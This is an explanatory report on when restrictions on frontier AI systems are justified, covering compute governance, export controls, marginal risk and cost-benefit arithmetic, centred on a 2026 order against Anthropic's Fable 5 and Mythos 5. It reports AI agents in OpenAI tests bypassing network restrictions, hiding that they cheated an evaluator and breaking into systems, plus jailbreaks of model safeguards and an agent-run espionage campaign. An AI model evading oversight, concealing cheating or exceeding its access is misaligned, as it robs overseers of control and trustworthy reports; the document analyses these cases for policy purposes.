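# When and how restrictions on frontier AI systems are justified

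## Frontier AI systems and the ways to restrict them

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them three days earlier, Asia Times reported. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain in *Lawfare* that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not sort users by nationality in real time.

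Fable and Mythos were frontier AI systems. A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model, together with the software around it, whose abilities match or come close to the best that exist at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write text, program, analyse images and operate a computer, whereas older software did a single job. Which models are at the frontier changes with every new generation. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven in May 2026.

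A restriction is any measure that stops, delays or puts conditions on building, releasing, hosting or using a frontier AI system. Governments impose restrictions by law or by order, and companies impose them on themselves and their customers. Whether a restriction is justified depends partly on what it can control, and chip factories, data centres and files of model weights differ greatly in how easily they can be controlled.

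### From chips to users

Frontier models run on specialised processors, often called GPUs after the graphics chips they descend from. Companies such as Nvidia design these processors, and contract manufacturers make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, which DW describes as dominant in advanced chips. TSMC depends on suppliers such as the Dutch firm ASML for the machines that print circuits onto silicon. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips. Some other inputs are even scarcer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the main advanced packaging process, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production.

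A government can restrict who may buy chips, or the machines and memory that go into making them. Many proposals start with hardware because computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts it. An inspector can find a building full of chips, a seller can refuse to ship them, and both can count them, which is much harder to do with training data or a model's abilities. The same paper cautions that existing policies assume technical means of control without demonstrating that they work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the kind of hardware that matters could also change. Barnett judges it considerably easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find those already sold.

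By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers. A cloud provider can refuse a customer, ask what a large computing job is for, or end the contract, and a government can require it to do any of these. Google and Meta, by contrast, both own AI hardware and use it to develop their own AI.

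The training run comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples and adjust the strength of the connections inside it whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly. The developer controls all of this, and outsiders see little of it. A law can require developers to give notice of a run, get approval for it or meet certain conditions.

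Lawmakers who want to single out frontier models usually do so by the number of calculations used in training. According to Sexton, the EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and the California and New York laws set it at 10^26. The count is a proxy for ability, but the relationship between the two changes over time. Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

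The training run produces a file of weights, the strengths of all those connections. The weights are the trained model, and whoever has them can run it. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models come to around one terabyte, about the capacity of a portable hard drive. He also notes that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model, a difference that matters for every restriction. So once a model is trained, the things to restrict are publication, copying and theft of the weights. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

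A developer usually offers a model to the public as a hosted service. It keeps the weights on computers it controls, its own or a cloud provider's, and customers send requests over the internet. The company offering the model, called the model provider, can block accounts or countries, filter requests and answers, watch for abuse, and give different users access to different abilities of the same model. This last practice, called graded access, was already in use in spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI limited their strongest models for cybersecurity to selected organisations, as Sexton notes. Instructions to the model are another means of control. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes three layers, in order of priority: the model provider's baseline rules, the rules of the company that builds an application on the model, and the user's requests. Lower layers cannot override the baseline,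 and the parties do not fully see one another's instructions.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers know their model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while users know their purpose but often not the weaknesses. No single party controls the whole chain from developer to user.

"Chain" is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used over 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations, and found a network with loops, where one company may be supplier, customer and investor at once. According to one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud. Rules for OpenAI, for Microsoft and about Chinese customers would each have applied to a different part of that arrangement. The network is also heavily concentrated,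 with the best-connected tenth of companies accounting for about 80% of the recorded ties. Some of that concentration reflects the method, since the search started from 36 large model providers and misses private deals.

However, concentration does not put anyone in charge. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow only its own work, and that the same is true of countries.

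### Hosted and open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The term is narrower than "open source", because most developers who publish weights don't release the training data and code. Bengio and colleagues describe several steps between full secrecy and full publication: use through an app, use through a programming interface, and permission to fine-tune (retrain for a special purpose) a model that stays on the company's machines. The developer keeps the weights at each of these steps, but can no longer control who has them once it publishes them.

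A provider can withdraw a hosted model by refusing requests, because the model runs on machines the provider controls and customers have no copy to run themselves. This can happen within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the shutdown the same day. Its other models stayed online. Control of the machines also lets a provider fix a fault for all users at once.

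A developer cannot shut off a model that users have downloaded, because each copy runs on the user's computer and needs nothing further from the developer. Websites where people share models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a listing down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users. But anyone who saved a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. Users can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples, and the developer cannot make them install a correction. Many users want the same features that make recall impossible. A hospital can keep patient records on its own servers, a small team can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, and independent researchers can look for flaws.

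The contrast between hosted and open-weight models has limits. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights has, in effect, an open-weight model, possibly a stronger one than any developer has chosen to publish. Other developers can also train a model on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation, and withdrawing the original does not affect the new model. But a downloaded model still needs chips to run on. A government could in principle monitor those chips, though Barnett expects this to be far harder than monitoring training, because it would have to cover even very small clusters.

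### Five families of tools

In an audit, someone outside the company examines a developer's systems and practices against a stated standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, reports that Illinois lawmakers required outside evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it. In a similar but voluntary arrangement, five large developers have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examine models before release.

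Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who submit to oversight would get permission to train potentially risky systems, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part.

An export control bars goods, software or technology from going to certain countries or foreign nationals without government permission. It can apply inside the country as well as at the border. The June order, for example, covered foreign nationals in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the US government had previously applied such controls to the chips that train AI, but never to a model.

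Provider duties and pressure apply to companies that offer AI models or rent out computers for AI. Duties are legal requirements, such as having to identify customers. Pressure has no legal force and works through requests, contract terms or the threat of a law. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties on both cloud companies and developers.

A pause is a temporary halt to training, testing or release, with a stated purpose and a condition for ending it. One company can pause a single model. Governments could also impose a much broader pause using the measures in the plan that Barnett describes, in which states forbid all training above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance.

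In the table, "undone" refers to how readily whoever imposed the measure can put things back as they were.

| Tool | What it acts on | Who must obey | Before or after release | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | A developer's tests, records and safeguards | Developers | Both | Easily, though published findings stay public |
| Licensing | Training runs, releases or large purchases of chips | Developers who need approval | Mainly before | The authority can waive the requirement, but cannot give back the time lost |
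| Export controls | Chips, chip-making machines, software and models | Sellers, exporters and model providers | Before, for chips; after, for hosted models | The government can lift the order quickly; buyers may have changed supplier |
| Provider duties and pressure | Rented computing power and hosted access | Cloud and model providers | Both | Easily for hosted access, which the provider can switch back on |
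| Pauses | Training, testing or release | Developers; in the widest versions also chip owners and states | Mainly before | Work can resume, but cannot recover the time lost |

None of the five families can recall weights that people have already downloaded. One measure can also belong to several families. The June order was legally an export control, and it became a general shutdown only because of how the company complied, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* shows. Fried notes in an analysis for the Hudson Institute that the order was also temporary, so for customers it felt much like a pause.

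### The dangers offered as reasons

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their evidence stops before December 2025, and later events have made some of it outdated.

Malicious use, or misuse, means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Documented cases include fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. CSIS reports that by April 2026 Mythos could find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. The same ability helps people who repair software, and Bengio and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Another worry is that a model could guide a novice through steps in making biological weapons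 that used to require an expert. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out in testing.

Loss of control is the malfunction that features most in arguments for restriction. It occurs when one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This can happen without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a different goal from the one they meant to teach. A serious loss of control would require a system that can undermine oversight, tends to use that ability, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some regard human extinction as a plausible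 outcome, while others think systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 could not pose this risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers noticed odd traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July. The episode does not meet the definition because people did stop the agents, but a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly concluded that this success does not assure that people could stop more capable systems. The incidents also began before any public release, at a stage when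 limits on customers' access do not apply.

Systemic risks are harms across society that come from very wide use of AI, even when each system works as its maker intended and no user means harm. Bengio and colleagues discuss two. The first is disruption of work. They cite an estimate that AI could perform or assist with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, though economists disagree about the effects on employment and wages. The second is that people become less able to think and decide for themselves as they rely on AI for judgement or company. EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, for the danger that a very capable model might cause large-scale harm.

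Legislators weigh the three differently. The American state bills that CSIS compared concentrate on catastrophes, which they define by deaths and by damage above a billion dollars. All cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and most add loss of control. The EU's rules also cover some society-wide harms, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

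## What makes a restriction justified

The argument for restricting a frontier AI system has six premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. The harm is grave and falls on people other than those who choose to use the system.
2. The system adds to that harm. What it adds, beyond what people could already do with other available tools, is its marginal risk.
3. The restriction still reduces the harm after people have turned to substitutes.
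4. No milder measure would do about as well.
5. The costs are in proportion to the harm avoided, including the costs to competition and to people who use AI for defence.
6. The restriction is lawful, someone independent can review it, and it ends when the reason for it does.

European and Canadian courts use a similar test, called proportionality, to judge government measures. They ask whether a measure serves a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, whether a less restrictive one would also work, and whether its burden is out of proportion to its benefit.

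### Grave harm to others

The case for restricting a whole AI system begins with harms for which punishment and compensation would come too late, such as an attack that kills thousands of people or disables a power grid. Many other harmful uses of AI do not justify restricting a whole system. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that identity fraud, for example, is already illegal. A court can punish the fraudster and compensate the victim.

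Critics respond that AI has not caused such harm. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to California's S.B. 1047 because they saw little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Newsom asked in his veto message for rules based on science and fact. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and reply that a short record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it was lost in 1986, and those successes made engineers more willing to neglect safety warnings.

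Events have since partly strengthened the premise. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the campaigns seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. So AI can carry out much of a real attack, but the claim that it will cause a catastrophe is still a forecast. A forecast can support a restriction if the probability that it will come true is weighed openly.

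### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) popularized the idea of marginal risk in AI policy. Kapoor and colleagues were trying to resolve a dispute over open-weight models. One group of researchers had shown that such models could give accurate information about pathogens able to cause a pandemic. Another had pointed out that the same information was on the internet. Both were right, but neither finding showed how much danger the models added.

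Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing how much risk a model adds. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without the model and the defences already in place against it. The remaining steps are to look for evidence of the risk the model adds, assess how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but none of them showed on its own that open models had increased the risk.

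They also worked through two cases. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open model to depict a particular person and existing defences were poor. They rated the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws as low, assuming that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. The abilities of models like Mythos have since put that assumption in doubt. The rating is out of date, but readers can see why because the assumption was written down.

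AI companies soon used the concept differently. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that, of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when an equally capable model has none.

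Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can know this. It cannot fully test a competitor's model or see all of its protections. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, whatever rivals do. People can also combine two models to do something that neither model can do alone. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company would be unlikely to persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

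A model's measured marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline of the technology of an earlier year, such as 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Under the newer baseline, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If ten successive releases each raise the existing risk by 5%, total risk rises by 63%. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against including every model on the market in the baseline, since some lack adequate safeguards.

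*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more bluntly that the concept of marginal risk "justifies unacceptable risk-taking" once institutions adopt it. To see how this could happen, suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%, and stopping one developer only lowers it to 96%. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds about three percentage points.

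The objection is a sound criticism of the developers but a weaker one of the premise, because restricting one system can remove only the risk that system adds. If two rivals will cause the disaster anyway, restricting the third does little good. The example implies that a government should restrict all three or strengthen defences against all three. A low marginal risk is therefore a reason against restricting one company's model, but not a reason to leave the whole field unrestricted.

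The June 2026 order against Anthropic is a test of the premise. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

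By the company's own account, the behaviour in the report carried almost no marginal risk. But Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. An official could reasonably have worried more about whether a wider bypass would follow than about the vulnerabilities in the report. By the end of June, no one had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. That is better evidence about the risk of a wider bypass than tests of what weaker models can do, which don't address it.

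### Substitutes and milder measures

A restriction can target a real marginal risk and still prevent little of it, because attackers may use another model, steal the weights or rent access under a false name. Defenders of restrictions reply that a substitute is often worse, and that making an attack slower or more expensive still helps. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British and American government tests of the open-weight Kimi K3 from July 2026. It never achieved the most severe kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged twenty. An attacker who had to settle for Kimi K3 at that date would have lost considerable capability. How many attackers would switch, and how much capability they would lose, has to be estimated case by case.

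Even an effective restriction isn't justified if a milder one would work about as well. In the Fable case the milder measure was a classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that it worked with the government to train a new classifier, which stopped the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, but those users lose only some answers, while the shutdown took both models away from everyone.

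Some milder measures apply outside the AI system. Kapoor and colleagues observe that access to information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack, and that stronger interventions might be possible at later steps in making a weapon. For example, a government could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers, which would also hinder attackers who don't use AI.

Officials can fairly reply that milder measures take time. The improved classifier did not exist on 12 June, and an authority that believes an attack is imminent can't be expected to leave a model running while engineers work on a filter. This is a good reason for a strong measure, but only until the milder one is ready.

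### Costs, review and an end

A restriction can reduce safety as well as sales. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, block ambiguous requests to find vulnerabilities, even from engineers who want to fix them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when the company disabled its models in June, firms and public bodies in allied countries had no notice and no claim under their contracts. They had done nothing to cause the concern. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls, while foreign partners had to wait.

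The harm to competition is harder to measure. Tech Brew quoted Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who called the suspension an "own goal" for the United States. It also reported critics' fears that tighter control would drive companies towards less restricted Chinese models, though this was a prediction, not a count of lost customers. If buyers do move, the restriction weakens the companies the government can supervise and strengthens those it can't, which can raise the risk it was meant to lower.

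Proportionality requires comparing the dangers of restricting an AI system with the dangers of leaving it unrestricted. Some people reject this comparison because they think no commercial loss can outweigh the chance of mass death. They would be right if restrictions only cost money, but restrictions can also endanger lives, for example by leaving a hospital unable to find the security holes in its own network.

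Review is the easiest condition for governments to skip when they are in a hurry. On the day of the June order, Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Secrecy can be legitimate, since a public description of a jailbreak would help people use it. But an authority can still disclose its reasons in confidence to a judge or a cleared expert, and it can announce what would end the restriction without describing the technique. After the controls were lifted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). His statement includes no standard that another developer could try to meet. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which any claim to control AI must come with a named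 person, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested.

Informal requests are even harder to review. Axios also reported that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the US government's request. When a company agrees to such a request, neither it nor its customers have an order to challenge in court.

### The expected-harm calculation

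Several of the premises can go into a single sum. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines that risk as the expected magnitude of harm, in line with the US standards agency NIST, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. For a restriction, the sum needs two further terms:

expected harm avoided = chance of a grave attack × size of the harm × share the system adds × share the restriction prevents

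In an invented example, a grave cyberattack has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, so the expected harm is $2 billion a year. A particular model accounts for 30% of this, or $600 million. Shutting the model down would prevent 40% of that $600 million, because some attackers would find other means. The shutdown would therefore avoid $240 million of expected harm a year, or $20 million a month. If it costs $15 million a month, its benefit exceeds its cost.

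Now suppose that rival models catch up, so that the restricted model accounts for only 0.1 of the harm.

| Invented example | At the start | After rivals catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a grave attack, per year | 2% | 2% |
| Size of the harm | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Share the system adds | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share the restriction prevents | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Harm avoided, per month | $20 million | about $6.7 million |
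| Cost, per month | $15 million | $15 million |
| Net result, per month | gain of $5 million | loss of about $8.3 million |

The same shutdown is no longer justified, although the model is as dangerous as before and the attack just as likely. With these figures, the restriction's benefits no longer outweigh its downsides once the added share drops below 0.225. A restriction on a frontier model can therefore lose its justification within months, even if nobody made a mistake, which is the practical reason for an expiry date.

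An analyst should avoid counting the same rival tool twice. The estimate of the added share should account for tools that attackers could already use just as well. Attackers' responses to the restriction, such as switching to an inferior model, theft and evasion, affect the prevented share.

The example also shows why a restriction should be compared with other restrictions as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a filter would prevent 0.3 of the added harm, compared with 0.4 for the shutdown, and would cost $3 million a month. At the starting figures, the filter avoids $15 million of harm a month, for a net gain of $12 million. The shutdown avoids $5 million more harm than the filter but costs $12 million more, so it passes the cost test only if the filter isn't available.

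### Where the calculation breaks down

The 2% figure was invented, and real analysts have little to replace it with. In one attempt, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert reviewers, and then estimates how much the models add. This method is workable for cybercrime, which has a long history, but applies less well to loss of control, which has no baseline without AI.

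Older industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant unacceptable. AI developers mostly set limits on a model's capabilities, a proxy for risk that leaves out who the attackers are and how well defended their targets are.

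Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with such high uncertainty. One alternative is robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many plausible futures. Whether it suits frontier AI is largely untested, but the invented example shows its appeal. If the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1%, the shutdown loses $14 million a month and the filter about $2 million. If the chance is 5%, the shutdown gains $35 million a month and the filter $34.5 million. Someone who doesn't know which figure is right has good reason to choose the filter, because it loses far less than the shutdown if the risk is low and gains almost as much if the risk is high.

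Catastrophic tails, which are very unlikely but enormously bad outcomes, are harder to account for. If the example also includes a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of a disaster costing $50 trillion, the disaster adds an expected cost of $5 billion a year, two and a half times that of the ordinary attack. With the other shares unchanged, the benefit of the shutdown rises from $20 million a month to $70 million. The result now depends on a guess about the chance of disaster, and nobody could tell from experience whether that chance was one in 10,000 or one in a million. Leaving the disaster out of the calculation is no better, since that amounts to guessing that the chance is zero.

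The sum also leaves out how gains and losses are distributed. A dollar lost by a small clinic abroad counts the same as a dollar saved by an American bank. A restriction can show a net gain even when the people who lose from it get none of the protection and have no vote in the country that imposed it. Compensation or exemptions can reduce that unfairness, but someone has to decide on them separately. Finally, the sum assumes the choice is made only once, although waiting may bring information that changes it, which matters most for pauses.

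### The burden of proof

When the numbers are this uncertain, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. The precautionary principle puts it on whoever wants to go ahead with something dangerous. Its mild form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Its stronger form requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they use it.

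The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that regulation creates risks of its own, so a rule against any step that might cause serious harm forbids both regulating and not regulating. In his view, people think the principle gives guidance because they notice some dangers and overlook others. The same problem arises with AI, since restricting a model that finds software flaws may stop one attacker but may also leave the flaws unfixed for the next. Sunstein did accept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability no one can estimate, provided that the precautions are not too costly or dangerous. That principle could justify restrictions on frontier AI, but anyone proposing one would still have to account for the dangers it creates.

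Adam Thierer takes the opposite position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society should deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. Regulators can't foresee most uses of a technology, and nobody sees the inventions that a permit system prevents. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a related argument about AI in remarks that Casper and colleagues quote. He says lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks. The position is strong where mistakes are small and reversible, but much weaker for the release of open weights, which no one can take back, and for attacks too large to put right afterwards.

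Advocates of evidence-based AI policy take a position between the two. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, recommends a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily, and research into the marginal risk of each kind of harm. Supporters of this approach still want governments to act in the meantime, and favour testing before release, more disclosure by developers, tracking of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

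Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but warn that a high standard of evidence can become a reason never to act. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies, for example, spent decades calling for more research. Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are easy to measure get studied more, and much of the research money comes from the firms that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues also object that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

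Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them register models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Ignorance about risk can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen such process measures and regard the burden of some extra paperwork as practically negligible compared with the risks.

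Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the burden. They argue that a rule based on the computing power used in training could lead regulators to investigate how laboratories train their models, which would be a substantial burden with no matching gain in safety. But they too think that reducing uncertainty is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. They would apply the rules to large developers as companies, to avoid disputes about which models are covered. Despite their different starting points, both groups support rules that mainly produce knowledge.

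Licensing blurs the distinction, because a slow or hostile authority can use the application process to achieve the same result as a ban. The evidence a rule needs therefore depends on how much it stops and how easily it can be undone. A duty to report incidents needs only a plausible concern, while an indefinite shutdown needs good evidence on all six premises. An emergency order can start with less evidence if it is short and the authority has to produce more to extend it.

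Courts also distinguish between the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade, and different parties can hold each. Developers hold most of the evidence about their own systems, and Casper and colleagues note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that could later be used against them in court. A government can require developers to run tests and hand over the results, and still have to show that those results justify a restriction.

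## Compliant users and serious adversaries

A hospital or software firm that loses access to an AI model will usually obey the rule, because it is easy to identify and has contracts and other things to lose. A criminal group hides its identity and has already decided to break the law. The same restriction can therefore greatly hinder the hospital but barely affect the criminals. Opponents of restrictions sum this up by saying that rules bind only the law-abiding. How far that is true depends on the adversary and on how long the substitutes stay worse than the restricted model.

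### Amateurs, criminal groups and states

A lone amateur has little skill and perhaps a few hundred dollars, and tends to give up when something doesn't work. They need the model for the steps they can't do themselves. They can open an account under a false name or download an open-weight model, though the largest ones, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, won't run at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. An amateur who wants a private copy therefore has to use a model up to a year behind the frontier or trust someone else's server.

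A criminal group has a few specialists and funds itself from its profits. It can buy accounts in bulk, rent servers and strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. It also cares about returns, so a restriction that makes one kind of attack slower may push it towards an easier crime.

A well-funded state has experts and years to spend. It can use false accounts and open-weight models, but it can also train its own models, improve them by distillation, or try to steal a frontier model's weights. If it lacks chips, it can smuggle them or rent computing power abroad.

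| Adversary | Skill | Money and patience | Most likely routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Low; relies on the model for the hard steps | Little of either | A false account; a small or older open-weight model |
| Criminal group | Mixed, with a few specialists | Enough for months, if the crime pays | False accounts in bulk; large open-weight models on rented machines |
| Well-funded state | High | Large budgets, years | False accounts, open-weight models, distillation, theft of weights, models of its own |

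AI is eroding the differences in money and skill between amateurs and serious attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government test from March 2026 that simulated an attack on a company network. One full attempt cost about £65, though no public model finished the attack at the time. In July, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, completed a similar 32-step exercise six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten tries, and an amateur can afford that many.

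Attackers already use open-weight models. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The safeguards on such models are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The study was published by Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but its result for GLM-5.3 fits what British testers found with other open models.

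### The arithmetic of screening

The most direct way to separate compliant users from adversaries is to check people before they use a model. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are serious adversaries, and its check stops 90% of the adversaries and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else. The check stops 9 adversaries and refuses about 10,000 legitimate users, so only about one in 1,100 of the people it turns away is dangerous. Adversaries are so rare that even a check with a low error rate refuses far more legitimate users than adversaries.

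Then some of the 9 go elsewhere. If 6 of them find another model that serves their purpose, the check has truly stopped 3:

refusals per adversary truly stopped = legitimate users refused ÷ (adversaries caught − adversaries who succeed elsewhere)

With these figures, the answer is 10,000 ÷ (9 − 6), or about 3,300. The provider can lower this number by making the check more accurate or by checking fewer people. Suppose only 20,000 users, including the 10 adversaries, ever ask for the dangerous ability, such as writing working attack code. If the provider checks only those users, it refuses about 200.

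| Who is checked | Wrongly refused | Adversaries truly stopped | Refusals per adversary stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 users, 1% error | 10,000 | 3 | about 3,300 |
| All 1,000,000 users, 0.1% error | 1,000 | 3 | about 330 |
| The 20,000 who ask for the dangerous ability, 1% error | 200 | 3 | about 67 |
| The same 20,000, but one more adversary disguises the request and gets through | 200 | 2 | 100 |

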